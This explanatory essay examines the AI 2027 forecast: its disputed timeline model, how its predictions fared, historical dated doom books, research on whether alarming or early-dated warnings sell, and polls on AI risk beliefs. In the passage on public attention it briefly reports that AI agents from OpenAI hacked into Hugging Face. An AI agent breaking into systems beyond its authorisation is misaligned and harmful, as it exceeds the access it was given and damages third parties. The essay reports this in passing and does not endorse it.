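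The team took some of the blame, admitting that it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode, and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the name had helped to focus people on dates more than the team had expected. He thought this was partly good, because many readers came to accept that powerful AI could arrive soon. But others fixated on 2027 or were annoyed to learn that it was not the team's median.

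One reader had suggested renaming the scenario, perhaps to "If AI was 2027", and warned that people would otherwise see any later change of forecast as an excuse. The team shared the worry but thought that a new name had large drawbacks and would only repeat what it had been saying from the start. It considered writing a companion called "AI 2032", based on Lifland's median. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project instead released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what its writers think governments should do. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario about AI and the economy, also has a year in its title.

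### The dispute over the model

The team published a mathematical model alongside the story to support the story's early date. The model estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's programming thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as "titotal" published a long critique of the model.

One of the model's two methods uses the "time horizon", which measures the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. At the start of the simulation, AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 15 minutes. The time horizon then doubles in 4.5 months. In the version that titotal criticised most, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that *n* doublings take

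4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by about the end of 2028. If every doubling took 4.5 months, 45 months would allow only ten doublings, bringing the time horizon to 256 hours, or a little over six working weeks.

The 45-month limit also doesn't depend on where the curve starts. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder. The team replied that the curve was a quick approximation for recent AI and shouldn't be applied to what the critic called "a sloth with an abacus". The team had also relied more on the second method, which estimates the gaps between doing well on tests and real work.

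Titotal also complained that the model treated the 10% figure as certain, although the result depends heavily on it, and that a graph the team had posted on social media did not match a typical run of the model. Titotal added that many other curves would fit the few data points just as well but give very different dates.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded the point about the graph, withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and paid titotal $500 from a fund for people who find errors. They still thought the model was the best available. They argued that nobody has data on some of the most important quantities, so a forecaster has to estimate them or leave them out. Someone certain that the time horizon had no built-in acceleration, but who accepted their other assumptions, would still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%.

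The criticism changed the forecasts. In a revised version, the two methods' median dates for the superhuman coder moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections. The team kept its main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, but the model had never been strong evidence for any particular year.

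By August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including disagreement about how sharply the time-horizon curve bends. It now relies most on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's middle estimate is that AI makes them work twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed multiple minus one) doubles every five months. He thinks that when the multiple reaches 20, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

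On those figures, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. Staff at Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast. Starting from that speed, the same calculation gives 13 months and a date in autumn 2027. The new method is easier to understand than the old one, but it still depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

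### The scenario against events

The team has also checked its story against what happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the story, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In August it put the speed at 70–90%. These are some of the individual results:

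| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best system solved 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| The leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was two months at most |
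| Automated coding is the main development of early 2026 | The team judged this chapter very accurate |
| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | The team had seen no sign of it by August |
| The leading company is secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by mid-2026 | The team doubted it, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against AI agents |

This is a good record for such a detailed story, though the team marked its own predictions. In February it averaged over categories because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a higher figure, 75%. In August it dropped the old test-score predictions, on which AI had fallen well short, so the higher speed may partly reflect that change.

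The team said its biggest error was about public attention. It had predicted that 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll in 2027, but the poll had shown no movement by August 2026. One reader argued that people had barely reacted even when AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that summer. A team member replied that *AI 2027* had predicted far less public awareness than the situation called for. The team had the impression that interest was growing, but the reader fairly pointed out that forecasters mostly meet people who already care about AI.

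By December 2026, reality had reached roughly the point where the story stops being about better programming tools. The story's most dramatic events come in 2027, when China steals the leading company's model, AI takes over programming and then research, and superintelligence arrives by December. Reality seems to be behind on the measure that matters most for those events, the overall speed of research on AI software. In the story, AI nearly doubles that speed by the end of 2026. The team's own estimates for August were lower, since faster programming doesn't give researchers more chips to run experiments on.

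In an interview on 27 November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo nevertheless said that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, the year in the title, but that this might happen in 2028 or 2029 instead. In August, his median forecast for a similar milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, had been December 2028. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagreed, and gave only a 10–20% chance that AI would set off a runaway acceleration of its own development within three years.

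Even in that conversation, Patel simplified Kokotajlo's careful forecast. Patel writes in his introduction that Kokotajlo "of course" expects superintelligence in 2027, a stronger claim than Kokotajlo made in the opening discussion. Patel also began by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he thought people would probably lose control of AI in that time unless somebody slowed the companies down substantially.

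Since August 2026, the team has based its forecast dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is useful for a government deciding whether to step in, but it makes the forecasts harder to check. If a new law delayed AI in 2027, the team could fairly say that its forecast had not been tested, although the title doesn't include that assumption.

### Earlier warnings with a date

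Publishers were selling disaster books with years in their titles long before AI. In 1967 Little, Brown, which later published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in America, brought out *Famine 1975!* by the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat. They argued that population growth would overwhelm food supplies by the mid-1970s and that America should send grain only to countries it could still save, which they thought excluded India.

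The book sold well, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich praised it in *The Population Bomb*. Terrible famines did occur in the 1970s, including one in Bangladesh in 1974. But new varieties raised India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and the worldwide catastrophe did not happen. In 1976 the Paddocks reissued the book as *Time of Famines*, with no year in the title.

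Edgar Whisenant, a former NASA engineer, used the Bible to calculate that Jesus would take believers up to heaven between 11 and 13 September 1988. His booklet, *88 Reasons Why the Rapture Will Be in 1988*, reportedly sold about 4.5 million copies, and its publisher sent ministers another 300,000 for free. When nothing happened, he moved the date by a few weeks, then by a year, with a new book for 1989. His later predictions attracted far less interest.

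The books about the "millennium bug" had a better reason for their date, because many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year and might have treated 2000 as 1900. In *Time Bomb 2000*, the software expert Edward Yourdon and his daughter Jennifer told households how to prepare for failures of power, banking and food supplies. Michael Hyatt's *The Millennium Bug* (1998) gave similar advice and became a New York Times bestseller.

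The date passed with only minor faults, and the books lost their market overnight. Hyatt's career did not suffer, and he later ran Thomas Nelson, a large Christian publisher. Companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, so the quiet New Year's Day could mean that the engineers' warnings had worked. But countries that had done much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that the advice to stockpile food was excessive, even if most of the repairs were worth making.

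People remember these books because their predictions failed, so they are not a fair sample for judging how often dated warnings are wrong. But they suggest that a book can stop selling once its date passes while its author's career continues.

Researchers disagree about how a failed date affects the people who believed in it. The standard source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small Chicago-area group that expected a flood on 21 December 1954. They reported that believers became keener to win converts after the flood failed to come. In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a study of Festinger's newly opened papers that contradicts this account. Kelly found that members had been seeking converts before the date, that many soon gave up the belief, and that the researchers' undercover observers had influenced the group. The book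 is therefore poor support for the common claim that a failed date strengthens belief, and a poor guide to how readers of *AI 2027* will react if its predictions for that year fail.

### A wrong date or a wrong argument

The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik called his 1969 essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* He had first thought of 1980, but a friend suggested 1984, after Orwell's novel. Amalrik expected a war with China to break the country apart along national lines. The war never happened, and the date was wrong, but the Soviet Union did break apart along national lines in 1991. Readers who dismissed the whole essay once 1984 had passed would have been wrong about the breakup.

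The Paddocks would still have been wrong if they had chosen 1985 as their date. They didn't expect farmers in poor countries to raise harvests quickly enough, but Indian farmers did so within a few years.

*AI 2027* makes several claims that could fail separately. If companies automate programming in 2029 and superintelligence follows within a year, only the date will have been wrong. If they automate programming in 2027 but research hardly speeds up, the story's central mechanism will be in doubt, whatever the predicted year. If superintelligence arrives on schedule and does what people want, the warning will have been wrong even though the date was right.

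An author can always protect a bad argument by saying that only the timing was wrong, as Whisenant did after each failed prediction. He changed his date only after it had passed, and always to a later one. Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised theirs before the deadline and in both directions, as people who respond to evidence do, though they may still be misreading it. The team has also bet $100 at even odds that superhuman coders will exist by the end of 2028, a year after the date in its title.

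## Does the market reward alarm, numbers and early dates?

Critics of popular AI warnings often suspect that frightening titles sell better than calm ones, that a number in the title helps, and that an early date attracts more attention than a late one. Any of these could be true without the others. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller with an alarming title that has no number or date. Researchers have tested negative wording in thousands of experiments, though not on books about AI. They have published very little about the effect of numbers, and the argument for early dates is mostly theoretical.

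### Negative words and clicks

The best evidence on whether the market rewards alarm comes from Upworthy, an American website that spread mostly uplifting stories through social media. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story. They chose about four, showed each to a random group of visitors and counted the clicks. Upworthy later gave researchers the records of 32,487 of these experiments, from January 2013 to April 2015.

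*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before seeing this part of the data, so they could not present a pattern they found in it as a prediction. They discarded experiments that had only one headline, which left 12,448 with 205 million impressions and about 2.8 million clicks. All the headlines in an experiment led to the same story, so differences in clicks reflected the wording, not the subject. The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary.

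In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise a rate of 1.40% to about 1.43%, or 32 more clicks for every 100,000 impressions.

The results for particular emotions give less support to the idea that fear sells. Robertson and colleagues expected words associated with anger, fear and sadness to attract clicks, but only sadness did. When the share of sad words rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between headlines), the odds of a click rose by 0.7%. The same increase in fearful words lowered the odds by 0.7%, and in joyful words by 0.9%. Anger had no detectable effect. Warnings about AI depend heavily on fear, so this counts against assuming that negative wording helps them as it helped Upworthy headlines.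 But the dictionary used to classify the words lists some under several emotions ("death" is both fearful and sad). Negative words also helped most in stories about government and the economy, which are closer to AI policy than most of what Upworthy published.

The statistical model uses the share of negative words in a headline, so one negative word in a six-word title would have two and a half times the effect it has in a 15-word headline, raising clicks by nearly 6%. By that estimate, "Dies" gave Yudkowsky and Soares's title a modest advantage. But clicking on a free article is a much smaller decision than paying $30 for a book, so the effect may not carry over to sales.

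Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. Both headlines in a pair were for the same story, and the researchers looked for features that were more common in the one with more clicks. Negative words helped again, while positive words made no significant difference. Words such as "I" and "she" helped slightly more than negative words did. A model that used all the chosen features, including length and readability, picked the headline with more clicks 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which suggests that alarm is only a small part of what makes a headline work.

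This supports the first result but is not an independent replication, because both teams used Upworthy's data. Matias (2024), who had helped publish the archive, announced that 22% of the experiments might not have assigned visitors at random, probably because a cache, a temporary store of web pages, showed everyone the same version for a while before moving on to the next. Both teams repeated their analyses without those experiments, and their results hardly changed.

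Plain language may matter too. Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024) described a study of headlines from Upworthy and the Washington Post, in which common words with fewer syllables attracted more readers. Gligorić and colleagues found no significant effect for a standard readability score, so the effect may depend on how researchers measure simplicity. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is both simple and alarming, so it is unclear from the book's sales which quality helped.

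### How a small advantage adds up

An editor at Upworthy could not have detected the effect of one negative word in a single experiment. A typical headline had about 3,800 impressions and 53 clicks, and an extra negative word would have added roughly one click. Chance alone often changes such a count by seven or more. To reliably distinguish a click rate of 1.40% from one of 1.43%, an editor would need about two million impressions of each version.

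Repeated testing can still change what a publisher produces, even if the staff don't intend or notice the change. Suppose half of a channel's draft titles are alarming, the staff test drafts in random pairs, and alarming titles beat mild ones 54% of the time. This figure is invented and generous, since all of Gligorić and colleagues' features together did only slightly better. After one round, 52% of the winners are alarming. If the staff write their next drafts in the same proportions as the last winners, the alarming share reaches 69% after ten rounds and 84% after twenty.

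The calculation assumes that audiences keep responding in the same way, but Upworthy's audience did not. The site's later headlines had lower click-through rates than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues think its style worked best while it was new. YouTube's own test selects titles by watch time, so a channel that uses it may also reject an alarming title that disappoints viewers.

### What people share

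People read in private but share in front of others, so the articles they share most may not be the ones they read most. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) covers 95,282 articles that the Guardian, the Daily Mail, the New York Times and the New York Post published between 2019 and 2021. Negative articles received 1.91 times as many posts on Facebook and Twitter as comparable non-negative articles. The difference was much larger on Facebook (98% more) than on Twitter (34% more). On Twitter, other users were also slightly more likely to pass on a post that linked to a negative article.

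The extra 91% can't be compared directly with the 2.3%, because the first figure compares whole articles and the second concerns one word. Watson and colleagues also did not run an experiment. An article about a flood is negative because of the flood, and readers may share it because they think their neighbours need to know. The researchers adjusted for the articles' topics and other characteristics, but no adjustment can fully capture how important a piece of news is.

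Earlier studies of sharing have produced conflicting results. Watson and colleagues cite one in which positive articles were more likely to make the New York Times' most-emailed list, and a Dutch one in which positivity predicted sharing better than negativity did. In their own data, negativity had mixed effects on the sharing of sports news. Alarm may well help a warning about AI spread further, but how much it helps probably varies a great deal with the audience and the platform.

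### Numbers

Marketers often recommend putting a number in a title, but large experiments offer little published evidence for or against it. Neither Robertson's team nor Gligorić's set out to test numerals. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) used Upworthy's experiments to study a broader set of cognitive, motivational, emotional and grammatical features of wording, but they did not test years in the titles of AI warnings.

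A few of the example headlines in Robertson and colleagues' paper contain numerals. One with a 4 and a 20, a slang reference to cannabis, won its experiment with a click-through rate of 0.94%. Another, which opened with "12 Minutes", lost with 0.21% against 0.92%. A third, which mentioned one little girl and five cartoons, came third out of four. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate emotional words, and the headlines in each experiment differed in many other ways, so they show only that a numeral doesn't guarantee success.

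Even a firm result for counts might not apply to years or probabilities. A fair test would show the same video under titles that differ only in whether they include a count or a year, such as "These jobs will disappear", "These 5 jobs will disappear" and "These jobs will disappear by 2030". A large YouTube channel could run this test in two weeks. Some may already have done so, but none seems to have published the result.

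80,000 Hours' most successful video had no number in its title, so a number isn't necessary.

### Why forecasters who agree may say different things

Economists have studied the rewards for dates and other forecasts more carefully than those for numbers in titles, mostly among people who predict economic growth. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) argues that professional forecasters with much the same information publish different predictions because they want publicity. Newspapers celebrate a forecaster who turns out to be right, but the forecaster gets little of the attention if many others made the same prediction.

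In their model, *N* forecasters all agree on *f*(*x*), the probability of each outcome *x*. The number who publicly predict that outcome is *n*(*x*). When an outcome occurs, those who predicted it share publicity worth *P* equally, so someone who predicts *x* can expect

*P* × *f*(*x*) ÷ *n*(*x*).

If predicting one outcome offers more expected publicity than predicting another, some forecasters will switch to it, and each forecaster's share of the publicity for that outcome will shrink. They stop switching only when *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*) is the same for every outcome, where *f*(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x* and *n*(*x*) is the number of forecasters predicting it. With *N* forecasters in total, *n*(*x*) = *N* × *f*(*x*), so the proportions of public predictions match the probabilities.

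Suppose 100 forecasters all think there is a 10% chance that powerful AI will arrive in 2027, a 30% chance that it will arrive in 2028–2030, and a 60% chance that it will arrive later. Those who name the right period share the publicity equally. If they all name the last period, each can expect 0.6% of the publicity on average. A forecaster who switches to 2027 will probably be wrong but would get all the publicity if right, and so can expect 10%, about 17 times as much. Others switch to earlier periods until 10 forecasters name 2027, 30 name 2028–2030 and 60 name the later period. Each can then expect 1%, and nobody gains by switching.

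In the basic model, people gain from making predictions that differ from others', whether earlier or later. An audience would therefore hear a lively disagreement among people who agree completely, but their predictions as a whole would be no earlier than their beliefs.

Forecasters usually care about accuracy too, so Laster and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the expected error, which pulls predictions towards the consensus. Forecasters who depend more on publicity should therefore stray further from it. The researchers tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American growth made by 129 firms between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, whose business depends on their own reputations, strayed furthest, while those employed by banks and industrial companies stayed closest. Over the whole period, 37 of the 38 firms with long records would have been more accurate if they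 had copied the consensus.

This fits the theory, but independent forecasters may also trust their own judgement more. If the theory carries over to AI, a writer who earns a living from books and interviews should have more reason to take an unusual position than a company planner deciding how many computers to order.

### Exaggeration and caution

Real forecasters also have different information. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who each have some private evidence in addition to what everybody knows. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on whichever is more precise. If the consensus date for AGI is 2040, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and both are equally precise, the honest forecast is 2035.

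Now suppose that many forecasters compete and the closest wins everything. Moving a little away from the honest forecast hardly reduces the chance of winning, but it reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize. With *τ* for the precision of the private evidence and *ν* for that of the common knowledge, the weight on private evidence rises from *τ*/(*τ* + *ν*) to

(√(*τ*² + 4*ντ*) − *τ*) ÷ 2*ν*.

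When the two precisions are equal, this raises the weight from 50% to about 62%, and the forecast moves from 2035 to 2034.

A forecaster who wants a reputation for good information has the opposite temptation, which is to move toward the consensus. If the audience takes forecasts as honest, it will infer from a forecast of 2035 that the forecaster's private evidence pointed to 2030. The forecaster thinks 2035 is more likely to be right, and so would rather seem to have had evidence for that date. A forecast halfway between 2035 and the consensus creates this impression.

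| What the forecaster does | Private evidence points to 2030 | Private evidence points to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 2035 | 2045 |
| Competes to be closest | 2034 | 2046 |
| Tries to seem well informed to a trusting audience | 2037 or 2038 | 2042 or 2043 |

Once an audience expects this caution, it is harder to fool, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecaster can then no longer communicate precisely.

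The table is symmetrical, so a contest leads forecasters to exaggerate late dates as much as early ones. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two incentives and finds that forecasts remain unbiased on average, whichever is stronger. The evidence from finance is mixed. Several studies of company earnings forecasts found exaggeration, but at least one study of share recommendations suggested that analysts imitate one another. Some evidence also suggests that younger analysts, who still have a reputation to earn, stay closer to the consensus. AI researchers who privately expected AGI soon may have had the same reason to keep quiet when most of their colleagues thought the idea foolish. If so, professional caution would have made public timelines too late.

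### What could favour early dates

To get early predictions from these models, one has to add a reason why early dates pay better. In the example of the 100 forecasters, suppose that attention for a correct prediction of 2027 is worth twice as much as for the other periods:

| Period | Probability that everyone accepts | Forecasters who name it | Forecasters who name it if 2027 pays double |
|---|---|---|---|
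| 2027 | 10% | 10 | 18 |
| 2028–2030 | 30% | 30 | 27 |
| Later | 60% | 60 | 55 |

Eight more forecasters now name 2027, and nobody has changed their mind about AI.

Impatience could have a similar effect, because someone who correctly predicts 2045 must wait longer for the publicity than someone who correctly predicts 2027. If forecasters therefore value the prize for the last period at half its face value, 14 name 2027, 43 name 2028–2030 and 43 name the last period. However, this calculation leaves out any penalty for failure, which early predictions would face sooner. Laster and colleagues found that reporters had good reasons not to identify the worst forecasters, who might otherwise stop taking part in surveys. Writers who warn about AI can't expect the same protection, since several newspapers eagerly covered the supposed delay to *AI 2027*.

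Laster and colleagues' forecasters earn publicity after the outcome, by being right, but an AI author who publishes a date in 2025 can sell books, attract viewers and give interviews that same year. The author's reward then depends on what interests people now, and a danger two years away is plausibly more interesting than one twenty years away. This is a reason to suspect that early dates are rewarded more, although nobody has tested this by offering audiences the same warning with different years.

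Some forecasters also want their audience to act. Marinovic and colleagues note that forecasts can be biased on average when forecasters want to push beliefs in one direction, unlike in the basic contest. Laster and colleagues cite an earlier study in which exchange-rate forecasters leaned towards outcomes that would benefit their employers, but found no similar pattern in their own data on growth. A campaigner who wants a treaty and a company head who wants investment both have a reason to say that AGI is close. They may also have chosen their work because they already believed it.

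The most direct evidence for a lean towards early dates is modest and comes from 2015. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, compared public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive with survey answers from similar groups of people. The survey answers were later, though the group thought the difference was probably less than a decade. A greater tendency for early predictions to reach the public would explain this difference.

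Podcast producers can make a minority view look like the majority view even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers sincerely expect AGI in 2027, and producers invite half of them but only 5% of the other 900. The audience then hears 50 guests who expect AGI in 2027 and 45 who do not, although only a tenth of the field expects it. Readers who look for dishonest authors would miss this effect, because it comes from the producers' choice of guests.

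### Fame and accuracy

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political and economic predictions that 284 experts had made over nearly two decades. The experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock also found that "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, made bolder predictions and were wrong more often than "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas.

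Fame may not have made anyone less accurate, since journalists may like the confident style of people who were already poor forecasters. Tetlock's hedgehogs predicted booms as well as disasters, so his findings suggest that the media reward bold predictions more than gloomy ones.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang reported in 2010 that economists who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes in the Wall Street Journal's surveys tended to have worse records overall. Someone who regularly makes extreme predictions will occasionally be right when nobody else is. One famous success is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the forecaster's other predictions are also available, though an unusual forecast about AI may still be right.

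### AI books by outlook

If the market strongly favoured alarm, alarming books about AI should do better than optimistic, practical or sceptical ones. Since 2023 publishers have advertised several kinds of AI book as New York Times bestsellers. Besides those already mentioned, these books include *Nexus*, in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that AI could take over the networks people use to share information; *Co-Intelligence*, a guide to working with chatbots by the business professor Ethan Mollick; and *Superagency*, an optimistic book by the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the writer Greg Beato.

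| Outlook | Book | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming, mainly about extinction | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Number 8 on the Times hardcover list, absent a week later |
| Alarming, mainly about loss of control | *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) | Outside Publishers Weekly's top 15 in its first week |
| Alarming, about several dangers | *The Coming Wave* (2023) | Times bestseller |
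| Alarming, about several dangers | *Nexus* (2024) | Times bestseller |
| Alarming, about jobs, power and extinction | *Obsolete* (2026) | Led new releases in two Amazon categories |
| Critical of the AI industry | *Empire of AI* (2025) | Times bestseller |
| Sceptical of AI's abilities | *AI Snake Oil* (2024) | No Times ranking in its publicity |
| Sceptical of AI's abilities | *The AI Con* (2025) | No Times ranking in its publicity |
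| Practical | *Co-Intelligence* (2024) | Times bestseller |
| Optimistic | *Superagency* (2025) | Times bestseller |

Alarm is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a bestseller. The two books that argue claims about AI are exaggerated have the weakest records in the table, which might mean that readers prefer to hear that the technology is powerful, for good or ill. But two books are too few to establish a pattern, and *AI Snake Oil* came from a university press, which might also explain its weak record. *Empire of AI*, which is also hostile to the industry, sold well.

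The authors' existing audiences seem to explain sales better than their outlook on AI does. Harari had already sold tens of millions of books. Suleyman and Hoffman were well known in technology, Mollick had a large newsletter, and MIRI spent four months gathering preorders for Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The result also depends on which books count as alarming. *The Coming Wave* and *Nexus* are alarming compared with *Superagency* but mild compared with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they count, alarming books have a good record of reaching the Times list. If they don't, only one of the remaining three is certain to have reached it.

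A table of well-known books also leaves out the ones that failed. Suppose publishers released 50 alarming books and 500 practical ones, and five of each became bestsellers. The two kinds would appear equally often on the bestseller lists, but an alarming book would have had a 10% chance of success and a practical one only 1%. A proper comparison would need the total sales of every AI book from a given period, and would have to account for the author's fame and the publisher's spending. No such study seems to exist. Until there is one, the sales of AI books give no good reason to believe that alarm greatly increases sales or that it reduces them.

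### Did timelines shorten because AI improved?

Popular works now give earlier dates than they did ten years ago. This could be because early dates attract attention, but the simpler explanation is that AI improved faster than people expected.

The simpler explanation fits the order of events in Daniel Kokotajlo's case. His median forecast for AGI was already 2030 by November 2020, before he had published either of his well-known scenarios. He moved it later during 2025, when *AI 2027* was making him famous, and earlier again in 2026. Someone following the publicity would be unlikely to have revised his forecast in that order, although newspapers also gave him plenty of attention for the supposed delay.

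People with nothing to sell have changed their forecasts too. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. Only aggregate results were published, so no respondent could become famous for an early date. Community forecasts on Metaculus also moved more than a decade earlier between 2021 and 2023.

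Comparing anonymous and public forecasts is a sensible way to look for strategic behaviour, but anonymity does not always make people candid. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a study of an anonymous survey in which professional economists behaved much as they do in surveys that print their names, possibly because they submitted the same figures they gave their clients. This is less of a worry for Grace's survey, since most AI researchers have no published forecast to defend. But researchers read the news, and popular warnings may have influenced some of their answers.

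Progress in AI therefore explains the general movement towards earlier dates better than publicity does. It doesn't explain why the best-known authors give earlier dates than most surveyed researchers. These authors may have better information, since several have worked at the leading companies. Producers and publishers may also prefer people with short timelines, and some authors may give dates from the early end of the range they find plausible.

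Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a test that could help show whether forecasts are honest once enough of the predicted dates have passed. If they are, nobody can tell from a forecast alone whether it will prove too early or too late. If forecasters exaggerate to stand out, the earliest dates will usually prove too early and the latest too late. If the market rewards early dates, public forecasts will be too early on average. The few results so far are mixed. *AI 2027* was somewhat too early about 2025, while superforecasters had thought AI's mathematics gold medal that year very unlikely.

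## Do these books and videos change what people believe?

People tend to view AI more negatively right after hearing a talk or reading a few pages about its dangers. Nobody seems to have checked whether they still feel that way a month later, and no poll shows that any one book or video has changed public opinion.

### What polls can't show

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, regularly asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It also asks how much they have heard or read about AI.

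| Survey | More concerned than excited | Had heard or read "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 26% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 33% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% (June) | 48% (February) |

Concern jumped in the first half of 2023 and has hardly moved since. *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and 80,000 Hours' video all came out between the surveys of August 2024 and June 2026, when concern rose by one point. They may still have had an effect, since concern might otherwise have fallen as people got used to chatbots. The survey question also doesn't mention extinction, so the results may not reflect changes in beliefs about it.

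The jump in 2023 is just as hard to interpret. It followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but two widely reported warnings came out in the same months, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. A poll can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the technology.

Questions about extinction have the same problem. The polling company YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March. *AI 2027* came out in April and might have frightened people, but AI companies also released better models that spring. Yudkowsky and Soares's book can't explain the rise, because it had not come out yet. Comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points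 out, so there are few other figures to check against.

Polls are also too imprecise to detect the effect of one book. Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which is equivalent to more than four million Americans. Even if a book persuaded a million people, the next survey would probably not show it.

Comparing readers with everyone else can't show whether books change beliefs, because worried people choose books that match their worries. In late 2024, 36% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, the figure was 49%. What they read may have worried them, or they may have read about AI because they were already worried.

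### A book talk at Harvard

One study surveyed an audience before and after it heard the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes at a public book event at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then interviewed him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including the idea that language models may be easier to make safe because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

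*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys of people at an event attended by about 180. Before the event, 129 people filled in a survey, and 113 filled one in afterwards. The researchers could match the responses of 89 people who did both. In the main question, people estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" by choosing one of seven ranges. The researchers used the middle of each range to calculate averages.

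The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer the second time, six gave a lower one and 54 did not change. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds more dramatic, but it means only that the middle person's answer was one range higher. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
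|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(The one other person had heard nothing about it before, and moved up.)

Of those with a little familiarity, 60% became more worried, while none of the ten self-described experts did. People who knew the subject well and people who didn't gave similar estimates before the event, but the less familiar gave higher ones afterwards. The experts may have already weighed the arguments, or they may have noticed weaknesses that newcomers missed. Only two people lowered their estimates, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

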